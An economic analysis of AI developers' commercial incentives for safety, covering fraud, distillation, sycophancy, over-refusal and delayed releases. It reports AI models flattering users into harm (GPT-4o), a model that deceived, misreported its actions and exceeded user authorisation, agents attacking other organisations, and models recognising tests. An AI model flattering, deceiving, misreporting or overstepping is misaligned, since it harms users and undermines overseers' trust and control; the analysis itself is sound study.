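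A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside the main model, and probes on the small model's activations detect personal data. Goodfire found that this cost a tenth as much as asking GPT-5 Mini to do the task, and one five-hundredth as much as asking Claude Opus 4.1, for similar accuracy. Llama needed the probes to do the job well. On a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, it scored 51% when Goodfire asked it directly and 96% with a probe.

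If the agents cost 100 to run and a language model acting as judge would add 20, a probe at a tenth of the judge's price brings the total to 102 instead of 120. A company that has to remove personal data anyway, perhaps because of privacy law, saves 18 by using the probe, while a company that would otherwise do nothing spends an extra 2.

Goodfire's figures also depend on what it chose for comparison. It set up the language-model judges itself and does not say that Rakuten had been paying for one. It also trained a considerably smaller model for this task, which found personal data at least as well as the probes did, so the probes may save nothing compared with that model. The probes' main advantage is that adding one for another kind of content takes little training and almost no extra computing. Rakuten did put the probes into use.

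Interpretability research might also lower costs unrelated to safeguards. Developers use language models to label huge collections of text, for example to find biases in training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this becomes expensive at scale and proposes an alternative based on sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into features that people can understand. Even a developer with no interest in safety would want a cheaper way to label data. But the savings would be a return on interpretability research, and the developer could get them without using the same tools to make its models safer.

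### Fewer failed runs

An agent that fails wastes the computing it used, and the user often runs it again. If an agent fails in a fraction f of its attempts and the user retries until it succeeds, a task takes on average

attempts per task = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose a monitor halves a system's failure rate from 20% to 10%. The number of attempts per task then falls, on average, from 1.25 to about 1.11. If each attempt costs 100, the cost per task falls from 125 to about 111. If the monitor also adds 1% to the cost of each attempt, the total is about 112, a net saving of about 13.

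There seem to be no published measurements of how much any particular safety measure lowers the cost of running AI systems. OpenAI's tests of Astra and Sol, described in the previous section, counted unauthorised actions and false reports but did not measure the computing they wasted. Savings are plausible, because an agent that admits it is stuck can keep its user from building on work that was never done. But such an agent may also hand back tasks that a less careful one would have completed, and a monitor that stops an agent by mistake causes a failed run.

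The developer would not always receive the saving from fewer retries either. When customers pay a flat monthly subscription, the developer bears the cost of each retry, so it gains when agents fail less often. But customers who pay per token also pay for the retries, so the developer loses some revenue when its agents become more reliable, unless customers respond by giving them more work.

### Stolen and resold access

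Security is a stronger case because theft harms the developer directly. The developer benefits from preventing it even if customers never notice the protection.

Much of the theft in 2026 involved access to models. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports on a service with about 880 users that sold access to Anthropic's models for 5–15% of the official price. The service paid little or nothing for that access because it used promotional credits, such as a $100 bonus from Amazon's cloud service. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) explains that other resellers leave bills unpaid or reverse their card payments. Whoever gave the credit or sent the bill still has to pay for the computing, so a developer can directly lower its costs by blocking fraudulent accounts. When the credit comes from a cloud company, though, part of the loss probably falls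 on that company.

A much larger market serves customers in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that prices can be as low as 10% of the official rate. The buyers include students, professors and hobbyists as well as AI companies.

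Hackaday notes that making fraud more expensive encourages fraudsters to look for easier targets. One developer's protection may therefore harm its rivals by increasing the attacks on them. Suppose developers A and B each lose 10 to fraud, and either can spend 6 on protection that sends all its fraudsters to the other. Protection saves A 10 if B is unprotected and 20 if B is protected, which is more than 6 in both cases. The same is true for B, so both developers protect themselves whatever the other does.

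If protection costs 15 instead, each developer should protect itself only if the other does. Both might then pay 15, even though each would have lost only 10 if neither had bought protection. Security spending can therefore be self-enforcing but wasteful for the developers as a group. It is more useful when it makes fraud unprofitable everywhere, so that fraudsters give up instead of targeting another developer.

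Stolen access to AI services often does the most harm to people other than the developer and its rivals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' access keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The developer may lose little from such a theft, and may even earn money, because the key's owner may have to pay for the usage. Its private return from detecting the theft then depends on whether it would otherwise have to refund the owner or lose customers.

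Resale also puts customers' privacy at risk, since a reseller that forwards their requests can read everything they write. Qian is more concerned that when thousands of people reach a model through the same reseller, the model's developer cannot easily tell who is misusing it. Some of the harm from misuse falls on the developer, but most falls on the victims.

Stronger identity checks can also cause harm. According to the identity security company Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would require some new customers to show a government identity document and take a live selfie. Qian found that each new kind of check had led to a new business that helped people evade it, including a trade in other people's biometric data. Many of the people whose data is traded are already disadvantaged, and a developer that counts only its own fraud losses will leave out the harm to them.

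### Rivals that copy a model

A company can also use access to a model to copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic had linked Alibaba to a larger campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, it generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 800 per account.

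OpenAI found a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, the work a model does before it answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the activity began in the first week of July. On two later days in July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded. It attributed a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

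American security agencies have sided with the developers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), they accuse six companies, including Alibaba and the three that Anthropic named in February, of distilling U.S. companies' models. They conclude that distillation greatly shortens the time needed to train a leading model and reduces the cost. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data taken from other companies' models.

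Developers therefore have two financial reasons to prevent others from copying their systems. They save the computing that copiers use without paying its full cost, for example when a team shares a flat-rate subscription, and they keep customers who might otherwise switch to a cheaper copy. The second benefit is probably much larger, but nobody has published a figure for it. OpenAI complained to Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Protection against copying limits this by keeping the results of a developer's research private.

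The value of this protection depends partly on what other developers do. The agencies list versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models that DeepSeek copied. If Anthropic blocks a copier that can get similar answers from OpenAI or Google, the copier may still produce a cheap competitor. As with the computers in Kunreuther and Heal's model, each careless rival reduces what a developer gains from its own care. The developer still saves on computing, but the larger return may require several developers to act together. The agencies therefore recommend that companies share information about suspicious activity, and OpenAI gave its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

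Copying can take sales from the developer, but the buyer may be pleased with a cheaper product. The public has more reason to worry about safety, since OpenAI warns that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Developers will probably put most effort into protecting the abilities that earn the most money. Most of the agencies' examples of copied abilities are of this kind, such as programming, legal work and customer service. Copying a rarely used ability in biology could be far more dangerous, but the developer would lose few sales.

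The agencies also advise developers who suspect copying to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the answers are less useful for training. If a developer does this to an honest customer by mistake and the customer doesn't notice the worse answers, the developer bears little of the harm.

### Theft of the model itself

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be more serious than copying its answers, because the thief could run the whole model without paying the developer or keeping its safeguards. Developers have a strong commercial reason to prevent this, since much of their spending on research and training went into producing the weights.

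Suppose a theft would cost a developer 1,000 in lost business and do 5,000 in damage to everyone else, and a security measure lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point. The measure is worth 10 to the developer and 50 to everyone else, so it is worth buying overall at any price below 60. The developer will buy it at a price of 8 but not at 30. If the theft would do only 500 in damage to everyone else, the measure would be worth buying overall only at prices below 15, but the developer would still pay up to 10.

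The gap also depends on who steals the model. A competitor that sold access to it would take customers from the developer, so the developer has good reason to guard against that. A government that used it for secret cyberattacks might take no customers. The developer would then have little commercial reason to pay for the much stronger security needed to keep out a state, even though the public might be in greater danger.

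## Which safety measures cost developers money, time or users?

Safety measures can make a model worse at reasoning, drive away users or delay a release, and some safety work has no buyer. Researchers have found ways to reduce the loss of reasoning ability. Flattery is harder to fix because many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

Lost sales make safety less attractive to a developer, just as direct spending does. Suppose training a chatbot to flatter less costs the developer 1 and loses it 5 in subscriptions. The private return is then −5, so the developer gains from the measure (s + r > c) only if its share of the safety benefit is more than 6.

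### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers make one by further training an ordinary language model, mostly on problems in areas like mathematics and programming. The extra training can undo the model's earlier safety training, so developers have to teach it again to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this second round of safety training reduces reasoning ability.

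The researchers trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions and suitable responses. In one version of the experiment, the examples had a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, while in the other they contained long reasoning. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 new harmful prompts, two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

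Before the safety training, the model averaged 63.4% on the three tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful prompts. Training on short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also lowered the average test score to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on long reasoning lowered the test score less, to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful prompts.

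Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same underlying model. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with accuracy measured on GPQA alone.

| Reasoning model | Reasoning in the safety examples | Fall in accuracy | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Short | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| s1.1-32B | Long | 7.1 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek32B | Short | 15.2 | 44.4 |
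| DeepSeek32B | Long | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| LIMO32B | Short | 14.6 | 28.3 |
| LIMO32B | Long | 8.1 | −1.0 |

The long examples reduced LIMO32B's accuracy by 8 points and did not make it safer. Computing was a negligible part of the cost, since training s1.1-32B took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips.

A developer in this position might choose the weaker safety training. Suppose each point of accuracy is worth 2 in sales, and each one-point fall in harmful answers brings the developer a shared benefit of 0.6. For s1.1-32B, the long examples cost about 14 in sales and bring a benefit of about 18, while the short examples cost about 46 and bring about 36. The developer would use the long examples and sell a model that still answers nearly a third of harmful prompts.

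The long examples did the least damage to DeepSeek32B. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because another DeepSeek model had written them, so they resembled DeepSeek32B's own way of reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) applies this idea by steering a model towards refusing harmful requests, having it write its own safety examples and then training it on those. It reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning on two families of open models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method, which leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on examples of moderate difficulty, with several rewards that a program can check.

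Developers can also work on safety earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial text meant to improve a model's behaviour to the text from which the model first learns language. The method had a marginal effect on general ability and needs no new algorithms. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are easy to implement and do little harm to performance, as the dominance condition implies.

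*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (September 2025) concluded that these methods still left a slight loss. But models can be both good at reasoning and safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from Huawei, compared 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and found that the three safest were all reasoning models.

Safety training probably reduces capability only slightly in the models that leading developers now sell. Huang and colleagues trained models on reasoning first and safety afterwards, whereas DeepSeek designed the last stage of training for its R1 model to improve both together. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is both more capable than its predecessor and safer with harmful requests. This evidence is indirect. Measuring the loss would require a current model's scores with and without its safety training, which leading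 developers seldom publish.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o episodes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training on human feedback, the method that made chatbots useful, can cause it because people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. A developer that judges its product by ratings or by how often people return may unintentionally make the model more sycophantic.

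This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

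OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

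Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a fuller account for The New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users in the trial were more likely to come back to the new version each day. But after its release, OpenAI's most vocal users complained that the flattery was absurd. The company went back to its March version, which chief executive Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic, because reverting to an older one would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

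In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said was more than two-thirds less sycophantic, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Many users objected, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reports, and Altman admitted that it had underestimated how much people valued the old model. Users also disliked GPT-5's writing, and technical problems at its launch had made it seem less intelligent, so sycophancy was not the only issue.

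In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of its customers, or about 800,000 people, used the model, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*. If a tenth of them cancelled a subscription costing $20 a month, OpenAI would lose about $19 million a year, a small amount for a company then worth $500 billion. But these figures are weak evidence of how much other users want flattery, because only paying subscribers who manually selected GPT-4o could still use it.

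A developer may be able to keep some of these users without flattering them. OpenAI said it had improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026). A friendly tone may do less harm than agreeing with everything a user says.

OpenAI tried again to reduce flattery in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free and Go plans. The new version gave shorter and less flattering answers, but it made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its length-adjusted score on a test of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI changed the tone and the length together, so the reduction in flattery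 may not have caused these losses. The update may also have saved money, because answers on the health test were about 12% shorter and shorter answers cost less to produce.

### How much flattery do users want?

Experiments show that people like some flattery, but probably not an unlimited amount. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, participants read about a quarrel in which most observers thought one person was in the wrong. They imagined being that person, then read an AI's reply that either took their side or did not. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

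In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. The other person in the conflict bore part of the harm but had no say in which chatbot the user chose. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in the first experiment, and a friendlier tone did not affect how participants judged the conflict. This suggests that a developer could offer warmth without sycophancy.

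However, the alternative in the second experiment was a chatbot told to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, so participants may just have preferred support to criticism, and might have been as happy with a balanced answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested this by letting 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

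Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite preference after making an already sycophantic chatbot more sycophantic. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Each first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't. In a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

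These results could all be true if people like a moderate amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already be close to the level users like best. They tested 54 other models from eight companies and found about the same average level of sycophancy as in their ordinary chatbot, with no clear increase over time. Competition would then discourage extreme flattery like the April 2025 case, but a developer that removed nearly all flattery could lose users to its rivals. The topic also matters, since people may want more reassurance about a quarrel than about an investment.

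It is less clear how much harm the usual level of flattery does. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and people who talked to it were about 10% less willing to repair their relationships than those who talked to the critical chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. It made people's choices less extreme and reduced their errors on questions with a correct answer, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Developers lose little safety by keeping ordinary flattery if it does little harm, but the market rewards them for a harmful product if it damages relationships or encourages delusions.

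All of these experiments measured short-term reactions. Users might eventually leave a chatbot that keeps giving them bad advice, and a developer that tracked satisfaction over months could then find that honesty helps it keep users. OpenAI said after the April episode that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Refusing legitimate requests

A developer also loses sales when a safeguard blocks a customer who has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's safe completions reduce this problem for requests that a model can partly answer, but a filter that stops the conversation still leaves the customer without even a partial answer.

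Average refusal rates can understate how many users are affected. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's latest filter, a user who makes 100 requests has about a 5% chance of being refused at least once, if refusals are random.

Refusals fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as security researchers and biologists. Google DeepMind's improved probe, used alone, wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions. At that rate, a security researcher who asked ten such questions would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. Such a customer might well move to a developer with weaker safeguards, while most other customers would notice nothing. The lost sales may therefore be small overall but large in the markets where misuse is most dangerous.

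### Delayed releases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) says that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always describe its actions accurately. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. But it was less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

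The model's safety faults were also defects in the product. A business that asks an agent to update one database doesn't want it to alter another and misreport the result. OpenAI could therefore have held the model back simply to avoid disappointing its customers, not to put safety ahead of sales. But customers do value persistence, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off.

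The delay also fits a promise OpenAI made in May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, to treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a release even when trials with users went well. Until then, it had used deception tests mostly to track progress rather than to block releases.

Whether a delay is profitable can depend on its length. Suppose a new model would earn 10 a month more than the old one until a better model replaces both in six months, and releasing the new model with a serious fault would cost 15 in refunds and lost customers. If the developer can fix the fault in one month, waiting costs 10 in sales but avoids the loss of 15, so it is profitable. If the fix takes three months, waiting costs 30, and the developer would earn more by releasing the faulty model.

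OpenAI's other delays in 2026 are better evidence of a net cost, because the danger was mostly to outsiders. In August, the company slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because of its "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, according to TechSpot. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS quotes OpenAI's explanation that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

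Even these decisions were partly in OpenAI's private interest. They came after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and other organisations. A US senator had also threatened action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI has not said how much revenue it lost by waiting.

### Safety work without a buyer

Some safety work brings in almost no revenue even when it succeeds. Tests for catastrophic capabilities, for example, check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. A customer who uses the model to write reports gets the same product whether or not the developer has run these tests. The developer pays for the tests and gains only reassurance if they find nothing. If they reveal a danger, the developer may also have to pay for safeguards or delay the release.

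The cost of testing rises with the number of models. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, it said it needed tests it could run more often because its models were improving faster. It has automated many of these tests but still uses experts for detailed investigations. Cheap models need testing too. OpenAI classes even GPT-6 Luna as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, Infobae reports, although many of Luna's users pay nothing.

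Long-range alignment research looks for ways to control systems much more capable than today's, so it may not improve any product the developer can sell now. If the developer publishes a useful result, its rivals can use it too. Such research is sometimes profitable, as training on human feedback was, but a company cannot know in advance which projects will be. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 5% chance of producing a method worth 100 to the developer. Its expected return is 5, half its cost, so the developer would not fund it for commercial reasons alone.

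Withholding a dangerous capability can be the most expensive safety measure, because the developer loses what customers would have paid for it. Suppose an advanced biology feature would earn 50 a year, and the expected damage from misuse is 5 to the developer and 200 to everyone else. The developer earns 45 more by selling the feature, although the public would be much better off without it. Selling it only to vetted laboratories might keep 30 of the revenue and prevent most of the damage, but the developer would still lose 20 in sales to avoid a loss of at most 5.

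OpenAI's policy allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. If keeping the safeguards were the most profitable choice regardless of what rivals did, OpenAI would have no commercial reason to relax them in response to a rival.

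Developers seldom publish what they spend on this kind of work. Even a total safety budget would not show it, because that budget may also pay for reliability, protection against prompt injection and other work that customers value.

The table gives the likely sign of each measure's net return, which is its private return minus its cost (r − c). A measure with a slightly negative net return can still be dominant if the developer's shared benefit is large enough.

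| Measure | Likely net return | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training for reasoning models | Negative, but smaller with newer methods | Good for open models; weak for leading commercial ones |
| Removing extreme flattery | Positive | Moderate: users' complaints in April 2025 and one large experiment |
| Removing ordinary flattery | Negative in the short run | Moderate: several experiments and OpenAI's trials, but no sales figures |
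| Filters that block some legitimate requests | Negative | Good on error rates; weak on lost sales |
| Delaying a model that deceives users or exceeds its instructions | Unclear | Weak: one case, with no revenue figures |
| Delaying a model that could help attackers | Negative | Moderate on lost time; weak on lost revenue |
| Tests for catastrophic capabilities | Negative | Mostly argument |
| Long-range alignment research | Negative on average, with occasional large gains | Mostly argument |
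| Withholding a capability that customers want | Negative | Mostly argument |

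## Will customers, courts and insurers pay for safety they cannot see?

Customers, courts and insurers provide only weak rewards for preventing the largest AI disasters. Customers pay for safety when they can see the difference it makes, and with AI they mostly see failures that happen often, appear quickly and are easy to trace to the model. Courts can make a developer pay for some of the harm that customers overlook, but no more than the company is worth. An insurer could charge developers a yearly premium that reflects their risk of causing a rare disaster, provided it can tell careful developers from careless ones.

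### Why hidden quality earns no premium

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. People buying a used car can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer a price that reflects average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer even less, and eventually there may be only lemons left.

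Suppose buyers would pay 12 more for a model with a safety measure. As in the earlier example, the measure costs 10 and brings a shared benefit of 6, so a developer gains from taking it only if the private return is more than 4. If every buyer can check whether a model has the measure, the private return is 12, and a developer does best to take the measure whatever other developers do. If no buyer can check, all models sell at the same price. Buyers who think half of the models have the measure will pay 6 extra for any model. A developer gets this extra 6 whether or not it takes the measure, so its private return is zero. Developers therefore drop the measure, and buyers stop paying extra once they realise this.

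If only some buyers can tell the difference and reward it, the return is 12 times their share of the market, so more than a third of buyers must be able to tell before the measure becomes dominant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews economic models of product safety with the same pattern, in which care falls further below the efficient level the less customers can see. A company's reputation can partly make up for the missing information, but less so when there are many competitors or their products are similar.

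Unlike a used-car seller, an AI developer may not know the quality of its own product. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share offering described a model's ability to recognise a test as a "significant limitation" on judging its safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and it did not disclose its spending on safety research. A developer will find it hard to convince others that its model is safe if it isn't sure itself.

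### Which failures buyers notice

A company that gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a month will see about 10 failures if the model fails 1% of the time and 20 if it fails 2% of the time. It will probably notice the difference within a few months and can switch to the better model.

Customers can learn little about a developer's risk of rare disasters from its track record. If one developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1% chance, the first has a 99.5% chance of a clean record after five years and the second has a 95% chance. Customers who compare the two records will most likely see no difference, although the second developer is ten times as likely to cause a disaster in any given year.

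Delay makes it harder to know whom to blame. If an agent writes a program that crashes on the first day, the customer knows which model wrote it. But if a criminal finds a security hole in the program two years later, several people and other AI tools may have changed the code by then.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also distinguishes product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt third parties. Customers already give developers a reason to prevent product accidents, so liability for these accidents has mixed effects, and in some studies it made little or no difference to safety. Liability and insurance matter more for non-product accidents, such as when a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers. They also matter more for product accidents that are too rare for customers to judge the risk, such as when a coding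 agent introduces a fault into a major technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns.

### Client firms that bear the cost of accidents

Many of a developer's customers are businesses that build products on its model. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to pay for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety this incentive produces when one developer serves several competing firms.

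The developer first decides how much to invest in safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, through lost reputation or fines. A firm's cost of producing one unit is

cost per unit = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of data the firm collects for safety training, and n is the amount the developer collects. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost with no additional training, and β describes how quickly training reduces accidents.

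Each firm adds enough data to bring the total, k + n^ρ, up to a target:

target = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

A is the profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by 1, and λ is what the firm pays for each unit of data. If the developer has already reached the target, the firm adds nothing.

For example, let β and λ be 1 and let b × A be 400. With a total of x, accidents cost the firm 400 ÷ x and data costs 1 per unit, so the target is 20. The firm adds 15 if the developer's work contributes 5, and 8 if it contributes 12, so the product is equally safe in both cases.

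Tsoy finds that firms generally invest more than would maximise industry profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Winning those customers benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. With ten firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost reduction is worth four times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. Industry profit is then highest when total investment is 10, half of what the firms choose.

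When Tsoy also counts what buyers gain from the products, the best total in this example is about 19, close to the firms' choice, so the firms are not necessarily doing more than is best for the public. That figure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Including it can raise the best total, because training prevents accidents. It can also lower the best total, because safer products are cheaper to supply and people use them more, which leads to more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

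In the main version of the model, the developer pays nothing for accidents, so its private return comes from fees. A firm will pay more for an AI model that saves it money, and the two sides split the gain according to their bargaining power. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription, the developer gets half the gain. With a per-token fee, it gets only about 41% in the ten-firm example, so it invests less in safety.

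The developer's work helps all ten firms, but the developer captures only part of the benefit. If ρ is 0.5, data costs the developer 1 per unit and the fee is a subscription, the developer collects 6.25 units of data, although 25 would be best for the industry. It therefore contributes 2.5 to each firm's total instead of 5. The firms make up the difference, so safety is no lower, but they spend 25 in total to do this, and the developer could have done it for 18.75. They would be better off paying the developer to do more, but negotiating fees separately doesn't lead to this.

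With enough client firms, the developer does all the safety work and the firms do none. In the example, this would take about 80 firms if each firm's stake stayed the same. If the developer then does too little, nobody makes up for it and the products are less safe.

Tsoy's results apply to minor errors that more training steadily reduces, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, not to catastrophes. The model assumes that the firms are alike and that AI does not let one of them drive the others out of business. More importantly here, it assumes that the firms know how much the developer has invested before they agree on a fee. If they did not know, the fee would not depend on the investment and the developer's private return would disappear. The model therefore shows what well-informed business customers will pay for, and it is probably most realistic for failures they can count.

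### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Regulators could require a minimum level of safety from client firms. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the firms' own target changes nothing, and one above it increases investment. A very strict minimum could lead firms to stop using AI or the developer to leave the market.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests in safety first and a specialist that then adapts the product for a particular use and can make it safer. The two share the revenue. In this model, a rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

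For example, suppose each party earns 10 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the number of units it adds, so adding 5 units costs 25.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Final product must reach 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| Developer must reach 6 and final product 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 84 | 84 |

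Without a rule, the specialist adds 5 units whatever the developer does, so each unit the developer leaves out makes the product less safe and reduces the developer's revenue. Once the law requires the final product to reach 9, the developer can do nothing and rely on the specialist to comply. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business. Rules for both parties prevent the developer from relying on the specialist in this way. In the last row, they also make both better off, because each can count on the other to do more than it would have done alone.

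This doesn't happen in Tsoy's model because the firms already make up for whatever the developer leaves undone, even without a rule. Which model is closer to reality probably depends on the safety measure. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it could hardly remove dangerous biological knowledge from someone else's model. A rule that applied only to the developer's customers would be of little use for measures like the second.

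### A dispute that made one developer's limits visible

The best evidence that buyers pay for safety would come from sales of the same model with and without a safeguard, at different prices, but companies seldom sell models this way. In 2026, however, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) gave customers an unusually clear view of the limits Anthropic places on the use of its models.

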